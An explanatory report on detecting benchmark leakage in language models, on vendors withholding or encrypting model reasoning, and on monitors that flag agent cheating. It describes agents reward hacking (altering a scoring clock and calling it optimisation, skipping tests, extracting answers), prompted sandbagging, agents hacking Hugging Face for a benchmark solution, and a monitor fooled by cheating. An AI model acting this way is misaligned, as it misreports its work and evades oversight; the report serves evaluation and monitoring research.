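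A low score can be misleading too. Deng and colleagues found that most of the additional open models they tried tended to give the correct answer regardless of the instructions. A model that does this would score low even if it had memorised every option.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has memorised an answer should write nearly the same thing each time. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, turned this idea into a test called CDD, or Contamination Detection via output Distribution. The tester collects one answer at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely token at each step, and 50 more at temperature 0.8. For each of these, the tester calculates the edit distance (ED), the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the temperature-0 answer. The score is the share of the n samples that fall within a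 small distance:

$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha l]$$

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the temperature-0 answer, s<sub>i</sub> is one of the other samples, and l is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens. With α set to 0.05, two answers can differ by at most five tokens and still count as close. A score above 1% counts as a positive, so one close match among 50 samples is enough.

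Dong and colleagues built 2,224 test cases from models they had trained on known data. CDD was right about 71% of the time on both programming and mathematics problems. Min-K%, which needs logprobs, was right 56% of the time on programming and 53% on mathematics.

They then applied a stricter version to ChatGPT, counting only identical answers and raising the threshold to 20%. It flagged 41% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, for the November 2023 version of the model. It flagged none of 90 problems that the CodeForces website had published after the model's training cutoff. But ChatGPT solved 72% of the HumanEval problems and only 8% of the CodeForces ones, so the difference may partly reflect difficulty, since a model may write the same few lines for an easy task every time, even without having seen it in training.

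Dong and colleagues point out that two samples will rarely share the same 100 tokens if each token has an average probability of 0.95. The chance of matching a fixed 100-token answer is then about 0.6%, but it rises to about 37% if the average probability is 0.99. A capable model could plausibly be that confident when it writes routine code. The researchers also tested a version of HumanEval with translated descriptions and altered function definitions. The share of flagged problems fell to 11%, and they took this as evidence that difficulty didn't explain the flags. But ChatGPT's success rate also fell, to 47%, so the comparison doesn't settle whether difficulty was the cause.

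*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) warns of false positives on multiple-choice questions, whose answers can't vary much. Small models can cause false negatives. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) found that their answers varied more even when they had memorised the material, so the usual threshold did not suit them. The study set a new threshold using examples that the models were already known to have seen or not seen, which an outside tester normally can't do.

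### Comparing scores on original and rewritten questions

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, look for the effect of leakage on the score instead of signs of memory in the answers. If a model does much better on a benchmark than on similar questions, its benchmark score probably overstates its ability. The new questions may be harder or easier, though, so ConStat uses other models to correct for the difference:

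1. Create or choose a reference benchmark. It can contain rephrased versions of the original questions, new questions of the same kind, or questions from another benchmark for the same skill.
2. Test a group of reference models on both benchmarks. The study used 20 models, plus a simulated model that guesses at random.
3. Fit a curve, H, that predicts a model's original score from its reference score.
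4. Test the suspect model, M, on both benchmarks and subtract its predicted original score from its actual one.
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to obtain a p-value.

If S is a model's score, the estimated inflation is:

$$\hat{\delta} = S_{\text{original}}(M) - H(S_{\text{reference}}(M))$$

In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so its score is inflated by an estimated 35 percentage points. The researchers count a p-value below 5% as a positive result.

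The researchers tested ConStat on 61 models that they had trained on benchmark questions or rephrased copies. It detected 98% of them when it used new questions as the reference, and 89% of those trained on the original wording when it used rephrased questions. Among publicly released models, it estimated that leakage had raised Mistral 7B's score by about 8 points on GSM8K and Llama 3 70B's by about 7 on a set of science questions. Neither result came from rephrased questions, which did not produce a positive for any of the 20 reference models, so rewording alone can miss leakage that new questions reveal.

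Differences in format between tests can produce false positives. When another mathematics test, MathQA, was the reference, Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than the curve predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspected that the gap came from format rather than memorisation. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, which suited Phi-2's training, while their MathQA test required it to choose an answer immediately.

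Results are also unreliable for the model that wrote the new questions, because they may be unusually easy for it, which would raise its reference score and hide leakage. In Reddy M and Karmakar's study, GPT-4o paraphrased 100 MMLU questions and then scored 9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, while the six models lost an average of 5 points. Some of that gap could be chance, given the small sample. If the benchmark also leaked to the reference models, ConStat measures only how much more the suspect model gained from the leak than they did.

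ConStat depends less on API features than the other tests because it needs only scores. However, the tester must run many models on two benchmarks, and each model must stay the same throughout.

### Restrictions on temperature, prefixes and recitation

Sample-similarity tests need control over temperature, which some newer models do not offer. OpenRouter lists temperature and two related settings as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores them in requests. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same rule for that model. A script written for CDD would therefore run without an error but collect 51 answers at the same setting, with no true temperature-0 answer for comparison. The tester could compare the samples with one another instead, but would need a new threshold. Guided completion is less affected and can still find exact copies, but random sampling may change the output slightly,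 and repeated tests may give different verdicts.

Some APIs also restrict prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Prefilling lets a tester begin the answer with the start of a memorised passage, and can steer a model away from refusing. In 2025, Anthropic allowed it only with extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, turned off. According to *Model Migration Guide*, a guide for developers who use Claude, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return an error if a request contains a prefill. cormierjohn, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, reported the same problem with Opus 4.7 on the Databricks cloud platform. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefilling, although the newer Claude models do not. Golchin and Surdeanu's test can run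 without prefilling because it puts the fragment in the user's message.

Filters that block recitation obstruct guided completion more directly, because the test checks for verbatim copies. Google's API can stop a Gemini model's answer and give RECITATION as the reason. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Halas quoted documentation that attributes these stops to possible copyright violations. Someone replied that developers could not bypass the filter and suggested a higher temperature, which would make an exact copy less likely. The problem persisted in June 2026, when a developer's log in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* recorded an empty answer with the same code.

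A tester who counts a blocked answer as a failure to recall may miss a leak, but counting it as a positive would also be wrong. Halas hit the block while translating text from his own website, and a user in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* found that long strings of repeated syllables could trigger it at temperature 0. Other vendors may give even less information. According to the software company LlamaIndex, OpenAI's API reports a recitation block as `content_filter`, a code it also uses for other violations, while Claude may refuse in ordinary text or return an error.

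Slot guessing is probably less exposed to these filters because its answers are only a few words long.

### How OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used a more flexible version of guided completion in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many of the tests were faulty and because of training leakage. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name missing from the bug report. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and knowledge of the original fixes could explain how it met requirements missing from the bug reports.

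To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, original fix and hidden tests, then had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. It could change its instructions, questions and prefills as it went. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. In cases that looked like strong evidence of leakage, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the other model. Staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

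OpenAI found that all three models could recall details of some tasks. Gemini reproduced a Django fix, including its line numbers, when given only an identifier, so the recitation filter evidently does not stop every copy. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. This is weaker evidence of leakage because the fix consisted of deleting those lines. They were already in Astropy's public code, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark. OpenAI published one elicited example for each model but no count of affected tasks, so the audit does not show which model had the most leakage.

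OpenAI had better evidence about its own model, because GPT-5.2 recalled the `edit_only` parameter in its raw reasoning while attempting a task. For Claude and Gemini, OpenAI had only their answers to questions meant to draw out memorised material. Such answers can show that a model has information about a task, but not that the information helped it during a normal test. Repeating the audit on newer Claude models would be harder, since the published Claude and Gemini examples both used prefills.

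OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after its probing found fewer and milder cases of leakage there. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Questions written after the training cutoff

The main alternative to detecting leakage is to use questions written after the model was trained. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes both private benchmarks and ones that regularly add new questions. Private questions are not published, but a tester who sends them through an API still shares them with the vendor.

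OpenAI took the first approach with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, then unreleased, scored 100%. Concerned about leakage, the company built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On the new set, Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far fewer tokens. It also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

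This is good evidence that Astra's ability does not depend on having memorised ExploitBench, but it does not show how much of the 100% came from memory. If Astra had scored lower on the new set, the reason might have been memorisation of the old tasks or harder vulnerabilities in the new ones. Separating these explanations would require something like ConStat's correction, with many other models tested on both sets. The score on the new set is also imprecise, because each of its twenty tasks is worth five percentage points.

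Outside testers would have trouble repeating the experiment. The new set is internal to OpenAI, and the published results come from a version of Astra available through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for cybersecurity work, not the default version. OpenAI's announcement also gives no training cutoff for Astra, so readers cannot confirm that the vulnerabilities became public after the cutoff.

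Recently published tests can also contain familiar content. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT could restore a hidden word in about 16% of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its conference paper appeared in May 2022, after the model's stated training cutoff of September 2021, but much of its material came from older public sources such as Wikipedia. New questions also go out of date when cutoffs move. Dong and colleagues noted that OpenAI had moved the cutoff for ChatGPT and GPT-4 to April 2023, so questions written in 2022 no longer counted as new. Replacing those questions lets a tester measure newer models fairly, but it doesn't make earlier models' scores on the old questions any more certain.

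## How vendors return, summarise or withhold reasoning

OpenAI's best evidence of leakage in SWE-bench Verified came from GPT-5.2's raw reasoning, which OpenAI could read but its API customers could not. Vendors' APIs can return the raw reasoning, a summary of it, an encrypted copy, or only a token count, which gives the amount of reasoning but not its content. One response can combine several of these forms, as the sample response for the Django task did.

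### What each vendor returns

As of late 2026, the large American vendors do not return the raw reasoning of their leading commercial models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot offer open-weight models, and anyone who runs them can read their raw reasoning.

| Vendor | Readable reasoning | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary, if the tester asks for it and, for GPT-5 models, passes an identity check | Yes, on request |
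| Anthropic | Summary, which newer models return only if the tester asks for it | Yes |
| Google | Summary | Yes |
| xAI | Summary, in one of two request formats | Yes, in the other format |
| DeepSeek | Raw reasoning, from open-weight models | Not needed with open weights |
| Moonshot | Raw reasoning, from open-weight models | Not needed with open weights |

OpenAI has withheld raw reasoning since it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*, the company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Some users who asked the model about its "reasoning trace" received emails warning that they could lose access.

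Developers must request a summary with the `summary` setting. For GPT-5 models, their organisation must also verify its identity, which requires giving OpenAI a valid government ID, according to an article republished by O'Reilly. The summary may still be empty. A user reported blank summaries from GPT-5.2 in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A reply said occasional blanks were expected, particularly when a request includes a list of tools. Agent tests nearly always include such a list, so they may be especially likely to get blank summaries.

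Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, returned its full reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models later that year. At the time, Anthropic's *extended thinking* told customers who needed the full text to contact the sales team.

Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning text. The `display` setting controls whether the tester gets a summary or an empty block. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, but newer ones, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an empty block. A tester who moves a script from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 could therefore stop receiving summaries without seeing an error. Anthropic says it offers empty blocks so that the answer starts to arrive sooner. The customer pays for the hidden reasoning tokens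 under either setting.

A different model summarises Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic says only that the summaries preserve the key ideas. On Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so an older model's reasoning may look fuller in a transcript than a newer model's. Anthropic may also withhold parts of the reasoning for safety and return them as separate encrypted blocks.

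Several recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching the agent what they have just found and what they will do next. When summaries are switched on, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning. A tester cannot tell the two apart, and so could mistake a note written for the user for a record of the model's private reasoning.

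Testers cannot reliably get around these limits by asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer. On several recent Claude models, such a request may return a refusal in the category `reasoning_extraction`. A tester whose standard prompt asks for detailed working should check for this category before recording that the model declined the task itself.

Google also returns only summaries for its proprietary models, according to the O'Reilly article. xAI's practice depends on the request format, as AISI's Inspect documentation describes. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, an August 2025 post by the software group Mozilla.ai, listed xAI among the services that returned readable reasoning in a field called `reasoning_content`. Ollama, a program for running models locally, called the field `thinking`, and the hosting company Groq called it `reasoning`, so software written for one service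 could miss another's reasoning.

In 2025 DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own APIs also returned reasoning as readable text.

### Encrypted reasoning over several turns

Vendors return encrypted reasoning because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. The vendor may not store the conversation between requests, so the tester's software has to carry the reasoning from one request to the next. When the model calls a tool, the vendor returns the reasoning behind the call as an encrypted block. The software sends the block back with the tool's output, and the vendor decrypts it for the model.

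Each tool call can add another reasoning block. Anthropic's format stores the encrypted text in a field called `signature`, which the API also uses to check that Claude wrote the reasoning. If the readable part of the block was empty, text the tester adds there has no effect, because the API uses the encrypted copy.

OpenAI can also store conversations on its own servers. OpenAI's *websocket events* describes the encrypted reasoning as a way to continue a conversation when the customer has turned storage off or joined its zero data retention programme. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving models their earlier reasoning because this improves results and lowers costs.

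Mishandling reasoning blocks can affect a test. Anthropic requires testers to return them complete and unmodified while Claude is using tools. Software that keeps only `thinking` blocks will silently lose the parts that Anthropic withheld for safety, because those blocks have a different type. If the tester switches reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, the API may disable reasoning for that request without reporting an error.

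The tester's log therefore contains the model's reasoning in a form the tester can't read. In *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, the user 0o_MrPatrick_o0 reported opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and finding that the reasoning blocks held a 600-character signature and no text. Publishing such a log would not help other researchers read the reasoning. Anthropic holds the key, so it could in principle learn more from the log than the tester could.

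Publishing the blocks also risks releasing private information that nobody can see by inspecting the log. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* advises anyone removing secrets from a conversation to delete every reasoning block after the point where the secret first appears. A careful tester might remove all the blocks before publication, and then even Anthropic could not recover the reasoning from the published copy.

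### Replaying a run after an edit

With GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026, OpenAI changed how its API handles reasoning from earlier in a conversation. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the API now drops that reasoning if the customer edits the conversation's history, moves to a lower model version, or changes account or organisation. Shortening a tool's output or replacing old messages with a summary counts as an edit. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, adds that an edit removes the reasoning generated after the altered message, but reasoning from before it can stay.

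Anthropic introduced a similar rule earlier. By default, an edited request to an affected Claude model returns an error. The tester can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, and the response then lists what was dropped. According to a help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, the rule applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Testers with older and newer accounts could therefore get different results from the same edited conversation on Opus 5.5.

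These rules make it harder to find out why a model cheated. The obvious experiment is to replay the run with one thing changed and see whether the model still cheats. Suppose that at step 12 of a programming task, a command's output happens to reveal where the scoring code is, and at step 18 the agent alters that code. The tester suspects that the output at step 12 prompted the cheating, and can investigate this in several ways.

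| Replay | Earlier reasoning available at step 18 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the history unchanged and sample step 18 again | All of it | Measures how often the model cheats from this position, but not why |
| Edit the output at step 12 and keep steps 13 to 17 | Steps 1 to 12 only | Removes later reasoning as well as the clue |
| Edit the output at step 12 and let the model continue from step 13 | Steps 1 to 12, plus new reasoning | The new run may never reach a similar choice |
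| Add an instruction just before step 18 | All of it | The model has already seen the clue and reasoned about it |
| Give the run to an older model at step 18 | None from GPT-6.2 | The older model has to continue without the first model's working |

The second replay would normally be the most informative, because it changes only the clue. Under the new rules, the API also removes reasoning from the record. If the model cheats in 20 of 50 samples from the original history but only 5 of 50 after the edit, the missing clue could explain the fall. So could the missing reasoning, which may include a decision at step 14 to alter the scoring code.

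A control can help separate the two explanations. The tester makes a meaningless edit to the same output, such as adding a blank line, so that the API drops the same reasoning but the clue remains. If the model then cheats in 6 of 50 samples, the loss of reasoning accounts for most of the fall. If it cheats in 19, the clue probably matters. But both edited versions lack the reasoning from steps 13 to 17, and the clue may have a different effect when that reasoning is present. A tester running an open-weight model can avoid this problem because they can make any edit and keep the reasoning.

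OpenAI suggests adding a new instruction that tells the model to ignore an old one, instead of editing the original. This suits a developer correcting an agent's behaviour, but in an investigation it is a poor substitute for editing, because a model told to ignore an instruction may behave differently from one that never saw it.

The rules also make it harder for a second tester to reproduce a run. Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that created them or a linked one. If another organisation continues a published run from one of these models, the API drops the original reasoning without returning an error, and Claude continues without it. Anthropic says the restriction protects private information in shared or leaked transcripts.

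Ordinary tests can be affected too. Agent software often shortens old tool outputs or summarises early messages to save space, and Anthropic thinks such summaries will probably be the most common reason customers have to change their software. A tester who has not made the change may be measuring a model that keeps losing its reasoning, and so uses more tokens and is probably less accurate.

### The case for withholding reasoning

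Vendors justify these restrictions mainly as a defence against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body that several of the vendors founded, describes reasoning as a prime target because it records how a model reaches its answer. The answer alone may leave out steps that another model could learn from.

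Vendors have a commercial interest in preventing others from copying their models, but they also give a safety argument. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) warns that a copied model could acquire skills in cybersecurity or biology without the safeguards that limit their use. The copy might then help with an attack that the original would have refused.

Considerable evidence suggests that companies have tried to copy models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

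In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale, and listed the extraction of reasoning among their methods (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, researchers found in 2026 that they could recover encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and the vendors then fixed the flaw.

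Vendors also report that their defences work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

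These reports do not show how much a copied model gains from raw reasoning instead of a summary. OpenAI tested this by training two students, identical copies of a pretrained model, on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other from what customers normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions.

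After the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then gave the students additional reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the results became mixed. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only at the highest level of computing power that OpenAI tested, while the other student did better at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is computing power used at inference, when the finished model answers questions.

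OpenAI concluded that protecting raw reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but the experiment supports this only modestly. A company that copied a model would presumably continue training it, and further training removed the advantage of learning from raw reasoning at all but the highest level. That remaining advantage could still matter, since a well-funded attacker could afford to run the model for longer. The experiment gives no reason to withhold summaries, because the student that learned from summaries was the baseline, and OpenAI did not report on a student trained on neither summaries nor raw reasoning.

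### Objections from users

The O'Reilly article accepts that hiding reasoning makes distillation harder, but argues that it also leaves developers unable to diagnose errors. With the full reasoning, a developer can check whether a model misunderstood the question, made a bad inference, or reasoned well and then picked the wrong final token. A summary may make these cases hard to tell apart. The article calls for vendors to return reasoning in full and to handle any unsafe content in it as they would in an answer. Vendors would then not need separate safety redactions, though this would not address distillation.

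O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning from users, because they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If users can't see it, a faulty process may run for longer before anyone notices, and an agent may take a destructive action that someone could have stopped.

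Testers have a similar problem with small details, which a summary could omit even if it kept all the main ideas of the solution. GPT-5.2's telling recollection about `edit_only` was one such detail, mentioned in passing.

Neither the O'Reilly article nor O'Shei measures the harm done by withholding reasoning, so that harm is hard to weigh against the risk of distillation. The risk does not seem to justify treating every customer alike, because a known research organisation is less likely to be copying a model than a network of fake accounts. But vendors could not easily identify testers from their usage. Anthropic's February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, while a single pass through SWE-bench Verified would take 15,000 requests if each of the 500 tasks needed 30. A tester's account can therefore look more suspicious than a typical distiller's, and a vendor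 would have to know who the tester was before it could safely return more reasoning.

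## What reasoning text adds to the detection of cheating

The case for giving testers raw reasoning depends partly on how much the reasoning helps them detect cheating. Agents produce more text than testers can read, so testers commonly use a monitor, usually another language model, that reads the record of each run and flags suspected cheating. Several experiments have compared monitors that could read an agent's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions. The reasoning helped a great deal in one experiment and made little difference in another. In a third, the monitor missed far more violations when it had the reasoning.

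### METR's MALT dataset

To measure how well a monitor detects cheating, researchers need runs where they already know whether the model cheated. METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) because realistic agent tasks lacked public collections of such runs. MALT has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks.

METR looked mainly for cheating, which it calls reward hacking, and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. In one case of cheating, an agent that was supposed to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. Sandbagging makes a score too low instead of too high, but testers can use the same monitors to look for it.

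To find cheating, METR checked runs with unusual scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and had a model classify some transcripts. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 runs by hand and found that 1,014 were honest and 1,676 showed at least one of the behaviours METR was labelling. METR presumed the other 8,229 runs were honest and left them out of its tests of monitors. It estimated that about 6% of those presumed labels were wrong.

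Only 103 runs contained unprompted cheating. METR found no spontaneous examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. It chose this model partly because Anthropic's API still returned its raw reasoning. The model often mentioned its instructions while reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging too easy for a monitor to detect. METR therefore had another Claude model edit those passages to say that the agent wanted to sabotage the task instead of that it was supposed to. METR acknowledges that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that real sandbagging could be much harder to spot.

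The monitors processed each transcript in chunks. METR repeated the first five messages in every chunk to give the monitors the task context. Each monitor then output a score from 0 to 10 and a reason.

A tester has to decide how high a score must be to count as a flag. A lower threshold catches more cheating but also flags more honest runs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

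$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{cheat}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{cheat}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best monitors in METR's test scored 0.96 for cheating and 0.91 for sandbagging. These figures are imprecise because MALT has few cheating runs. The plausible range for OpenAI's o4-mini at detecting cheating, for example, was 0.79 to 0.89.

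### What the detection rates mean for 1,000 runs

In practice, a tester has to pick one threshold. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate (the share of honest runs wrongly flagged) of about 5%. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of cheating cases and 78% of sandbagging cases. METR summarises these rates as 80% to 90%.

What a tester would see also depends on how common cheating is. The table shows what these rates would produce in 1,000 runs.

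| Runs with cheating | Caught | Missed | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8–9 | 1–2 | About 50 | 14–15% |
| 50 | 40–45 | 5–10 | About 48 | 46–49% |
| 100 | 80–90 | 10–20 | 45 | 64–67% |

The cheating rate in the last row is close to the rates of attempted cheating that AISI found in its cybersecurity tests. If cheating is rarer, as in the first row, a reviewer has to read nearly 60 transcripts to find eight or nine real cases. Testers therefore need to check flagged runs before counting them as cheating.

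Adjusting the threshold may not help much. METR found that most monitors gave nearly every run a score at one end of the scale or the other, so a tester who can review only half as many runs may find that no threshold gives a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

### Results with the reasoning hidden

METR also hid the reasoning from the monitor, leaving it with only the agent's actions and other output. The monitor detected cheating about as well as before, but was worse at detecting sandbagging. According to METR, this is because a cheating agent usually leaves evidence in its code, while a sandbagging agent may submit something that looks like an honest failure. In one example, the model planned to show confusion, make some reasoning errors and then submit a formula. A tester who could not read that plan would see only a weak attempt.

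The result on cheating is tentative because METR could read the reasoning in only a few of the cheating runs. The result on sandbagging is partly due to the labels. Some labels, such as one for reasoning about the task, describe behaviour that may appear only in the reasoning, so a monitor that couldn't see the reasoning had little chance of finding those cases.

A monitor can also miss cheating that is in plain view. In one run, an agent had to make some code faster. It altered the scoring program's clock so that the code appeared to run 1,000 times faster, and described this in a comment as a performance trick. The o4-mini monitor gave the run a score of 0 and praised its legitimate optimisations. METR put little effort into improving the monitor's instructions, and thinks that better instructions or more capable monitors would prevent many such failures.

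### OpenAI's 2025 comparison

An earlier experiment at OpenAI found a much larger benefit from reading the reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored an unreleased model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini while OpenAI was training it on programming tasks. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. One version of the monitor read only the agent's tool calls and final output, and the other also read its raw reasoning.

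During training, the agent discovered two shortcuts that worked on almost every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them. Both shortcuts left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple text search and use the results as an answer key.

| What the monitor read | Sensitivity for early exits | Sensitivity for skipped tests | Overall sensitivity | Share of flags that were right |
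|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

In 1,000 runs with these shortcuts, the monitor would miss about 400 without the reasoning and 50 with it. The last column probably understates both monitors' accuracy. The answer key covered only the two shortcuts, so a correct flag for any other kind of cheating counted as an error.

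The monitor that could read the agent's reasoning also found other kinds of cheating. In some runs, the agent extracted the expected answers from test files. In others, it recovered a reference solution from compiled files that OpenAI had failed to remove. The researchers had no labels showing which runs involved these kinds of cheating, so they could not calculate how many cases the monitor missed.

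The apparent conflict between this experiment and METR's finding may come from the monitors, since GPT-4o was much weaker than GPT-5, the best monitor in METR's study. The code contained evidence of cheating in both studies, and in OpenAI's it was so plain that a text search could find it. But GPT-4o may have been unable to identify what a line of code was for without the agent's explanation. If so, a tester without access to reasoning can recover some of the loss by using a better monitor. The agents may have differed as well, since the reasoning of OpenAI's agent often made plain what it was doing. In one run, the reasoning was that a real solution would be hard and that the agent could "fudge" the function that the tests checked.

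OpenAI's figures are also old and come from one model in training and two simple shortcuts. Later models' reasoning text may reveal less about what they plan to do.

Reasoning text can be useful even when a monitor can flag a run without it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and The Decoder reports that they were trying to obtain a benchmark's solution. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered the investigation. The intrusion was already known, but the investigators also had to establish how and why it happened, and the agents' actions alone may not be enough to establish that.

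### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Testers usually get no more than reasoning summaries from the leading commercial models, but neither METR's comparison nor OpenAI's included a monitor that read summaries. Testers therefore can't infer from a sensitivity of 95% with raw reasoning how well a monitor would detect cheating from summaries.

In a related test, METR had a model rewrite the reasoning in four ways, for instance by making it shorter and vaguer or by mixing several languages, to imitate hard-to-read reasoning that researchers had seen in real models. The monitors did about as well on the rewritten versions as on the originals.

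This is mildly encouraging for testers who rely on summaries, particularly for sandbagging, where hiding the reasoning entirely had made detection somewhat worse. It is less informative about cheating, because if removing the reasoning makes little difference, rewriting it is unlikely to make a larger one.

Vendors' summaries may also leave out points that METR's rewrites keep. In one example, the original reasoning described finding a password, discussed whether sharing it would be a security problem, and concluded that the account was probably fictitious. METR's vague version used broken sentences but kept all of those points. In addition, a vendor's summariser may follow instructions that customers cannot see.

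Such omissions should matter less when the evidence also appears elsewhere. Suppose a summariser drops the incriminating passage half the time. If the agent has also edited the scoring code, the monitor can still find the edit. But if the agent has deliberately made a plausible mistake, the passage may have been the only evidence, and the monitor would miss about half the cases it could otherwise have caught.

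A tester could use MALT to measure how much harder it is to detect cheating from summaries of reasoning than from the original text. About 4,400 of MALT's transcripts include reasoning, and METR has published a large part of the dataset. The tester could have a model summarise the reasoning, then run the same monitor with the original text, with the summaries and with no reasoning. The result would apply only to the tester's summariser, not to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but it would show how much a competent summary tends to lose.

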